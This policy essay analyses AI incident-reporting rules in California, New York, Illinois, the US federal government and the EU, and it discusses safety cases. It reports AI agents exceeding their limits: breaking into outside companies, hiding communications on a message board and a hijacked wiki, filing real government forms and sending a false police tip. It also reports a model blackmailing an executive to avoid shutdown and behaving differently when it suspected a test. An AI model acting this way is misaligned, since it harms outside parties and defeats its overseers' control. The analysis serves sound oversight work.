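Wiener's public position seems to have shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in if Newsom had signed it. SB 1047 probably did have a better chance of covering it than SB 53, because it included cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request, and it did not require deception. But the event still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about risk. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment earlier.

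Wiener was running for Congress, so he had political reasons to draw attention to his vetoed bill. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August 2026 the company called on lawmakers to amend the law "to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI has an interest in this change because it had already been criticized for its own incident, and a stronger law would make its competitors disclose theirs. That interest does not make the proposal a bad one. Large contractors who pay for safety equipment have a similar reason to want inspectors to visit competitors who do without it.

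In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a detailed guide to carrying out SB 53. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the law's general approach. They argue that governments that make rules too early may lock in the wrong precautions, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public authorities check what they say. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES.

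Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say California must make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. If the law is meant to collect evidence, its reporting duty does not serve its main purpose, because it did not apply to the best-known control incident of the year. The published frameworks and quarterly summaries may still provide useful evidence, but they mostly describe companies' own plans and assessments, while an incident report can show that a plan did not work.

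### New York, Illinois and California's next law

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena. A company that had an incident like the break-in could therefore argue that it need not report it in any of the three states. The New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. A shorter deadline helps in an emergency, but it would have made no difference in July, when OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack a day after tracing it to its own models.

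Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws for restricting how officials can share what companies tell them about the internal use of their models. They give the example of an Illinois state agency that holds important information but lacks the expertise or authority to act on it. The federal government would usually be better placed to respond to a national security threat, but only if a state could pass the information on.

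In early September, Wiener, the New York legislator Alex Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech called on AI companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Wiener wrote SB 53 and Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, so their call for a voluntary pact suggests they did not expect those laws to be enough.

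SB 53 does not require outside audits. An earlier version would have required them every year from 2030, but the Legislature removed this provision before passing the bill. California has since moved back towards outside audits. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors.

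On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop tougher AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the announcement by the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

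- have the state set minimum safety standards for all AI companies;
- require independent testing during training, development and use;
- expand incident reporting;
- require companies to have a verified way of shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- give the state power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

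With these powers, California would regulate AI developers much more like governments regulate dangerous workplaces. HSE can stop dangerous work on a building site, and New York City can refuse to let it start. Under SB 53, Cal OES can only read what developers send it. The new powers would also make incident reports more useful, because officials who learned that agents had escaped from a test environment could order the company to shut the model down. But companies might then be more reluctant to report, as employers are when a report may bring an inspector. California would need a way to find unreported incidents, such as giving the independent testers access to security logs.

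The recommendations are not yet law. During the campaign to succeed Newsom, neither Xavier Becerra nor his Republican opponent would commit to the requirements Newsom had called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra won, and after the recommendations came out he promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. He also said that AI companies should not judge the safety of their own products, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

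At the start of December, Newsom was planning another executive order, which would let agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before the Legislature passes them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Preparing early could save time, because an agency needs skilled staff before it can judge a safety test, as England's Building Safety Regulator found. But an executive order cannot make a control incident reportable if it falls outside SB 53's definition, and only the Legislature can change the definition. Legislators should soon have Cal OES's first yearly summary, and can compare its incident count with the dozens of incidents that the governor's office already knows about.

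## Anthropic's misdirected test submissions and US federal incident reporting

In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had filed visa applications with the US State Department and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Nobody was hurt, so California's SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. Anthropic told the authorities anyway, about two weeks after it found out. It had taken months to find out, and a stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay.

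### Twenty visa applications and a murder tip

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that it filed one application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

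On July 18, an Anthropic model sent a tip through the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the model posed as someone who knew about the case. The tip does not seem to have taken up police time, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists cases where its Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or got around a fee or an access token to reach data. The company says all of this had minimal real-world impact and was much less serious than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. That is fair judged by the harm done, but a detective who believed the tip might have questioned an innocent person, and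 the police did not know that an AI model had written it.

| | Event | Anthropic found it | Authority told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 |
| Murder tip | July 18 | More than two months later | Early October |

The total delay before an authority hears of an incident has two parts:

$$\text{event to notice} = \text{event to discovery} + \text{discovery to notice}$$

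A reporting deadline that starts at discovery limits only the second part of the delay. About twelve weeks passed between the murder tip and Anthropic's public disclosure on October 9. Telling the police at the moment of discovery would have saved at most two and a half weeks. Anthropic would have met even California's 15-day limit, had it applied to the visa applications, if it found them on September 23 or later.

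The first of the 20 visa applications came at least two months before the others, so a company that had noticed it within a few weeks could have prevented the rest.

Builders rarely face this problem. OSHA's deadline for reporting a serious injury also starts only when the employer learns of it, but when a worker falls off a roof, the employer usually knows within minutes. An AI developer may run tens of thousands of tests and keep a long transcript of each. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need almost twelve working years to read them all. The company therefore depends on software to pick out the suspicious ones, and someone has to specify what the software should look for.

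A better rule would keep the deadline running from discovery and add a separate duty to monitor. For example, a developer could have to review within a week any case in which a test agent sends information to an outside website. Starting the clock when the company should have known would punish a company that searches its old records, because any incident it found would already be overdue for reporting, and a company that never searched would be safer. Each report could also give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that officials could see which companies take months to notice incidents.

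### What the White House demanded

The White House responded the day Anthropic published its account. The Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The task force's leaders called this process "not optional" and warned that they would not tolerate late notification.

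This probably did not create a legal duty. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding that AI companies had signed with the president, but it cites no statute. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement does not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and did not discuss any new laws or rules. It gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

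The government can still pressure a company that stays silent. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public. A company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one might be open to such a suit. But without a statute, a developer that signed nothing could probably ignore the demand.

The demand also has no reporting threshold. The statement does not specify whether every attempt by an agent to cheat on a test is an "incident", or how fast "immediately" is. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a reporting system that would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards), and he will have to answer both questions.

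### Control incidents and near misses

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The ninth is to notify the government. All ten are voluntary, but the same administration also called reporting compulsory within a week of the document's release.

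The agencies' definition of a control incident covers "significant uninstructed actions" that breach an operator's stated or implied limits. These limits may define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. It can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

Older definitions fitted such events badly. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident mainly concerns threats to information systems, such as break-ins without lawful authority. In March 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of their filings. In the visa case, for example, the model used a public form in the ordinary way, and the State Department's systems worked as intended.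 Under the new definition, the model plainly went outside its task, and the remaining question is whether 20 incomplete applications were "significant".

That word leaves much to the company's judgment, as do the conditions in SB 53 and the rules for British divers. The agencies ask companies to set their own severity criteria and have left a common scoring system to future work. Until there is one, two developers could reasonably classify identical incidents differently.

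A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is an earlier stage than a near miss in construction, as a comparison makes clear:

| | Building site | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A precaution fails, but nothing further happens | An inspector finds loose bolts in a scaffold | The agent tries to submit the live form, and a filter blocks it |
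| The dangerous event happens, but harms nobody | The scaffold falls onto an empty pavement | The agent submits the form, and an official discards it |
| Somebody suffers harm | The scaffold falls on a worker | The agent's false tip leads to an arrest |

In construction, a scaffold that falls without injuring anyone is a near miss. The federal definition sets a lower threshold for AI, counting the submitted form as a full control incident and only the blocked attempt as a near miss. This lower threshold suits AI because developers can learn from events long before anyone is injured. It also means near misses could be extremely common, so a quarterly count with a description of the most worrying cases seems more sensible than a separate report of each.

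Under the definition, an attack is not primarily a control incident if an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid on a web page, because the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. This is awkward because a company that has just found an agent doing something strange may not know whether an attacker was involved. An AI developer could report in two stages, as is done in England for dangerous defects in tall buildings. It would first report what the agent did, then explain why once it had investigated.

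### Evidence and causes

The agencies' fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. This is more urgent after an AI incident than after a building-site accident, where a broken scaffold usually stays where it fell. In July, OpenAI erased its agents' message board when it repaired a software service. A company that wants to learn from an incident needs to copy the agent's transcript, its instructions and the state of the affected computers before anyone starts repairs.

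Engineers use the evidence for a root-cause analysis, which means asking why each failure happened until they reach something they can change. In the visa case, the analysis starts with the model submitting the wrong form. The practice form failed to load, and apparently the model had no instruction to stop if that happened. The test computer could reach the live internet. No alarm led anyone to the submission in May. Each of these problems suggests a different repair, and an after-action report would list the repairs, who is responsible for each, and the deadlines.

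Several of the federal practices would have helped. The agencies recommend telling agents clearly what the limits of a task are, limiting them to approved websites where possible, and sending any other traffic through a monitored gateway. They also want companies to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents after an incident. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the isolated environments in which companies test AI models.

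Anthropic chose a blunt version of the same remedy and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This should stop test models from filing real forms. But customers will use Claude on the live web, so tests without it may miss important behaviour. A realistic copy of a website would solve this, but a faulty copy caused the misdirected submissions.

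The practices do less for the people affected by an incident. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. This works if the victim notices something, as Hugging Face did. The State Department and the Philadelphia police had no chance to notice, because the forms gave no obvious sign of where they came from. Developers could fix this with little effort by making test agents identify themselves to the websites they visit.

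### Why a candid report is risky

The details that make an incident report useful can also help someone sue the developer. Suppose an engineer writes that the practice form had failed several times before and that a colleague had suggested cutting off internet access. Another company could use that sentence to prevent the same mistake, but a plaintiff could use it to show that the developer knew of the danger and did nothing. A cautious lawyer would advise the engineer to leave it out, or to write to the lawyer instead so that the developer could try to keep the whole investigation confidential.

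Anthropic's earlier disclosures led to repeated questions. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in had prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that its models had breached three other companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Representative Greg Casar led a congressional demand for information in August, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether anybody had warned it of the risk and whether it could now confirm that there had been no other incidents.

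A member of Congress could reasonably ask these questions. But an honest "yes" to the first would help anyone suing Anthropic, and any company that had not finished looking would take a risk by answering the second confidently. In October the White House described the visa applications and other actions as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. A rival that had never checked its transcripts received neither a letter nor a rebuke.

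The choice between reporting and silence can be written as a rough inequality. Let R be what a report costs the company, H the cost if a hidden incident comes out later, F the fine for hiding it, and p the probability that it comes out. A company that cares only about money will report if

$$R < p\,(H + F)$$

Suppose that lawsuits and lost business would cost the company $5 million whether it reports the incident or someone else reveals it. Suppose also that the fine for hiding the incident is $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, and that a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being revealed. The expected cost of staying silent is then $600,000, compared with $5 million for reporting. To make reporting cheaper, the state would have to raise the fine above $45 million or, with the fine unchanged, discover more than 83% of hidden incidents.

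Legal protection would instead lower R, the cost of reporting. If a company that reports promptly could expect costs of $400,000, and one that hides an incident still risked $6 million, reporting would be cheaper even with the present fine and a 10% chance of discovery. These figures are invented, and companies also report because they think it right or expect a leak. Anthropic reported without the prospect of a fine. But builders' behaviour suggests that the cost matters, since employers fail to report about half of serious injuries even where the law requires it.

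### Four choices in designing a reporting system

Governments should base their decisions about whether reports are compulsory, whether they lead to punishment, who may read them, and who investigates on what the reports are for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) makes this point about the many overlapping rules on reporting cyberattacks, and Wei and Heim make a similar one about AI. Slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish incident reporting from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments continuously exchange information so that all of them learn.

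| System | Is reporting compulsory? | Who receives reports | What a report leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, severe injuries | Yes, within 24 hours | The regulator | Possible inspection and fines |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No | NASA, which removes names | No penalty for most unintentional violations |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, 2022 | Yes, within 72 hours | CISA | Limits on the use of the report in court or by regulators |
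| California's SB 53 | Yes, within 15 days | The state emergency office | Exemption from public records requests |
| White House task force, October 2026 | "Not optional", but no penalty named | A system still being designed | Unclear |

In the aviation scheme, pilots report mistakes to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalize them. If a pilot strays off course and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. The waiver does not apply to crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The scheme is good for learning about mistakes that nobody else saw, but it is less suited to serious incidents, because a pilot can choose not to report and the public never learns which airline was involved.

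The 2022 cyber law requires companies to report incidents and protects those that do, and it would be a better model for control incidents. It covers operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, under detailed rules that CISA writes. Courts cannot admit a report as evidence, and regulators generally cannot punish a company based on the report alone. This protection does not cover the underlying facts, so a victim can still sue and demand the computer logs. A company that fails to report does not get the protection. It can receive a subpoena, and officials may share its response with prosecutors.

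A law that freed AI developers from paying for the harm they cause would leave victims to bear the losses and remove the kind of incentive that workers' compensation gives builders. A law that protects only the report avoids most of these problems, although victims would still find it harder to prove what the company knew.

The administration seems to be moving towards protecting companies that report critical incidents. The task force has urged federal agencies to limit these companies' regulatory liability, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. Agencies can limit their own enforcement, but they cannot stop private lawsuits or cases brought by states. A 2015 law shields companies that share information about cyberattacks, but in November it was due to expire within weeks, according to *Trump AI task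 force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Even if Congress renews it, the law probably would not cover a model that fills in the wrong form, because it concerns threats to computer systems.

Secrecy can also delay the discovery of other breaches, as the events of July show. Anthropic went looking for breaches because OpenAI had published an account of its own. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to an agency that filed it away, Anthropic might have started searching months later. But Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October disclosure, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A reasonable compromise is for the authority to receive the full report and quickly publish a version that explains the failure without identifying the victim. The developer's name should normally be public, since there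 are too few large developers for anonymity to work well.

OSHA often leaves investigation to the employer and checks too little afterwards. AI developers currently investigate themselves or choose an outside group and agree what it may examine. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not write or enforce the rules, so it can criticise the regulator, the FAA, as well as the airline. Lawyers cannot use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. An AI equivalent would need the power to demand records and staff who can understand them. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a good first case, but investigating 20 discarded visa applications this way would be wasteful.

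Somebody must also decide which company has to report. If a travel agency uses Claude to prepare visa applications and Claude files a false one, the agency and Anthropic might each assume that the other will tell the government. British law makes one "responsible person" report each building accident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the report from its May workshop, still lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

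### What would need an act of Congress

The task force can ask for reports and the three agencies can explain how to prepare them, but a general duty to report, backed by penalties, needs a statute, and so does protection from private lawsuits. Congress would first have to choose what triggers a report. The federal definition of a control incident is a better starting point than SB 53's because it does not require injury or a billion dollars of damage. To make it enforceable, legislators could replace "significant" with a list of observable events, such as an agent sending false information to a public authority.

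A 72-hour deadline for a first notice would match the cyber law, and developers could easily meet it if the notice did not have to explain the cause. Outside audits would do more than a deadline to reduce late discovery. An auditor could plant a harmless breach in a company's test records and see how long the company takes to find it, or check a sample of old transcripts for incidents nobody reported. The agencies already recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, but a developer can decline.

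How a federal law treats state law may be the most contentious choice. Companies want one national rule, and a developer that had to send different forms to California, New York and Illinois during an emergency would have a legitimate complaint. A federal law could accept one form for all of them. But if it also cancelled the states' powers and copied their high threshold, the public would have less protection than it has now. The Occupational Safety and Health Act offers a compromise that has lasted more than fifty years, under which a state may run its own safety programme if its rules are at least as effective as the federal ones.

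## The EU's reports on AI models, and safety cases for AI

The European Union already has the kind of statute that Congress would have to pass. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed a code of practice that commits them to justify a model's remaining risks in a report before releasing the model. This model report is the closest thing to a safety case in current AI regulation, but no official has to accept its argument before the model goes on sale.

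### Two sets of duties

The AI Act has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A high-risk system is one used where a mistake could seriously harm someone, such as software that ranks job applicants.

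| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | National market surveillance authorities |
| When the duties start | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | December 2027 for most, August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and lifts |
| When fines start | August 2026 | After the duties start |

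The European Commission originally expected companies to start reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems in August 2026, but amendments to the AI Act that year postponed the main rules for these systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains the high-risk reporting duty. National authorities check high-risk systems after they go on sale, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

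The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for the most advanced of these models: test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises developers to work out which of their older models are still in the transitional period and to document why.

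Few companies have these duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the duties would apply to 5 to 15 developers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most capable models.

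### How a developer justifies the risk

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that doesn't sign must prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

A signatory first writes a framework setting out how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each major risk, the framework defines tiers based on what a model can do. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model.

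In an invented example, a developer defines a tier for models that can break into a small company's network in at least 20% of attempts. Its new model succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts (12%) on a practice network. But with only 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24%, which would put the model in the tier. The testers may also have failed to bring out the model's full ability. If a skilled criminal could double its measured success rate with better tools, the rate would also be 24%.

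The code therefore requires an "appropriate" safety margin to allow for uncertain tests, later improvements and precautions that might fail. It does not specify the size of the margin. The developer in the example could run more attempts, set itself a lower limit, or add the precautions it had planned for the higher tier. It has promised not to proceed if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable.

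The developer then writes the model report, before it puts the model on the market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the framework to the safety policies that AI companies already publish, and the model report to the "model cards" they issue with each release. The model report has to do more than describe the model, however. Measured against the parts of a safety case, it comes out like this:

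| Part of a safety case | What the code requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | The developer chooses its own criteria |
| Argument | A "detailed justification", including safety margins | The developer need not link each claim to its evidence |
| Evidence | Test results, risk estimates and a description of precautions | The tests are new and hard to interpret |
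| Assumptions | Assumptions about how people will use the model, and foreseeable conditions that would undermine the justification | The developer may not foresee the important ones |
| Independent review | Outside evaluators test most new models, and the AI Office receives the report | Nobody outside has to accept the argument |
| Updating | The developer keeps the report up to date | The developer must notice that something has changed |

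The requirement to state what would undermine the justification is especially good. If the Nimrod safety case had contained such a list, it might have included "crews use the hot pipe only while starting the engines", and anyone who flew the aircraft could have corrected it.

Independent review is the biggest gap. An offshore operator cannot run a platform until HSE accepts its safety case, whereas an AI developer can send in its report and release the model. Outside evaluators test the model, but the code does not require them to approve the developer's reasoning. They need not be involved if the developer considers the new model at least as safe as an earlier one.

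No law in force in December 2026 appears to require the developer of a general-purpose model to write a safety case by that name. Some older rules for particular industries apply to products that contain AI. For example, companies that make health software for the National Health Service in England must write a clinical safety case, whether or not the software uses AI.

### From proposals to a published example

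The 2024 paper *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, describes four arguments an AI developer could make in a safety case. The first is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A developer that cannot show this could argue that its precautions would stop the model from causing one, or that the model would behave well even without them. For models much more capable than people, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust. Each argument is harder to prove than the one before, so the burden on the developer grows as models improve.

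Buhl and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the two regulatory uses described at the start, also recommended that companies use safety cases in their own decisions. But they thought developers and researchers had more work to do before anyone could rely heavily on them.

Anthropic published an early attempt at a safety case in October 2025, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. It wrote the report as practice for the fuller cases it had promised to make for more dangerous models. The report's main claim was that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misdirected actions was very low, though not negligible.

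The main argument was that a model could do serious damage this way only if it had both a persistent dangerous goal and the ability to pursue it without being caught. Anthropic was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had neither. Anthropic did not think this argument was enough, so it also examined specific ways the model could cause a disaster, such as planting hidden flaws in its successors or copying itself out of the company.

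Anthropic supported the first half mainly with tests of how the model behaved. It supported the second with tests in which the model had to complete a secret task while another AI system watched for suspicious behaviour. It also described its security and monitoring. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the report with access to passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning.

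The weakest part of a safety case for AI is the evidence about the model's goals, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut it down, and gave it access to emails revealing that he was having an affair. The model blackmailed him 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. The scenario was contrived, and the stated belief may not have caused the difference, but the gap is large enough that developers should address it in a safety case.

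In 2025 the model's limited abilities partly made up for this weakness. That part of the argument is less convincing now. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had used a hidden message board for weeks before the company understood what they were doing, and Anthropic's own models had broken into three companies. These incidents involved later models, so they don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude Opus 4, but a developer could not simply reuse the 2025 argument for a model released today.

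### Objections particular to AI

A simple calculation shows how much damage test-aware behaviour does to a safety case. Let p be the probability, before any testing, that a model is dangerous, and let f be the probability that a dangerous model passes the tests anyway. If safe models always pass, the probability that a model is dangerous after passing is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p f}{p f + (1-p)}$$

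Suppose p is 10%. If only one in ten dangerous models would pass the tests, a pass reduces the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If nine in ten would pass because they recognise the tests, a pass reduces it only to about 9%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the result.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, looking for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test, and watching what it does after release. They can also argue that the model is incapable of causing harm, although a model could deliberately fail capability tests to seem weaker than it is. None of these measures lets anyone estimate f with much confidence, so a safety case should not depend on good behaviour in tests alone.

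Risk is hard to measure even if the model behaves normally. A builder can compare the silica in the air with a legal limit based on decades of medical studies. AI developers have no accepted way to convert a test result, such as how often a model breaks into a practice network, into a probability of real harm, and the result itself depends on the tools and time the testers gave the model. The code lets developers express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Critics can reasonably worry that a long document based on such estimates will falsely reassure people, as the Nimrod safety case did.

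Supporters of safety cases can answer that developers must still use the same poor evidence to decide whether to release a model, and that writing the argument down at least lets other people see the gaps. A developer with weak evidence can also make a narrower claim, for example that the model is safe for 100 vetted customers to use for three months. This is a good reason to require developers to write model reports, but not for a regulator to treat a completed report as proof of safety.

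AI also changes much faster than an oil platform. A developer may replace a model within months, and can give an existing one new tools at any time. If a developer connects a chatbot to the internet, a report written about it in March could be wrong by June. Signatories have to test their models repeatedly during development and update their reports, which should help if they do it promptly. The code may become outdated faster than the reports, since its drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

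The last objection is that regulators lack the expertise to judge these arguments. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before its new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the leaders of the drafting group had called for 100 people in its AI safety unit. They also wanted the Commission to pay more and recruit faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done to attract researchers from the leading companies.

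The AI Office has fewer documents to read than England's Building Safety Regulator. If ten developers each released four major models a year, the Office would receive 40 reports, about the number of applications the building regulator decided in a month. The Office's difficulty is checking technical arguments from developers that have more computing power and know the models far better.

Outside evaluators can do some of this work. The code recommends giving them at least 20 working days before release and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with few safeguards. But developers choose these evaluators, so the AI Office still needs enough experts of its own to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one.

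### Incident reports and their deadlines

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines that depend on the type of harm, as Kodama and Chen set out:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
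| Somebody's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

As in California, the clock starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it, but the developer only has to include what it knows at that point, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The developer then sends an update every four weeks, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report is much more useful than the short description that SB 53 requires, because engineers at other companies could learn from the causes if the AI Office passed them on.

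The code also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure developers a little, but it protects them less than the American cyber law, which keeps a report out of court. Act legal, a law firm, doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

Near misses have a smaller role in the EU's reports than in British construction. A near miss does not by itself require a report, though the final report on an incident must include any related patterns the developer has found, such as data on near misses. It is also unclear which incidents are serious enough to report. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

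OpenAI reported the 2026 Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act required this report but might not require reports of future incidents. Under the code's five-day limit, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report. California's limit would have allowed ten more days.

OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents targeted in May, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). The independent security researchers who revealed the incident said that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this account, and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing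 serious to report, but it decided for itself whether the incident was serious and had an interest in the outcome.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly to communicate with one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both articles seem to draw on the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them has probably misunderstood it.

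The wiki takeover also fits none of the code's deadlines well, because nobody stole anything and the agents did no measurable harm. A rule like RIDDOR's for dangerous occurrences would cover it, since the agents clearly went where they were not supposed to. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, as they did with RubyGems, so the AI Office cannot rely on developers' reports alone.

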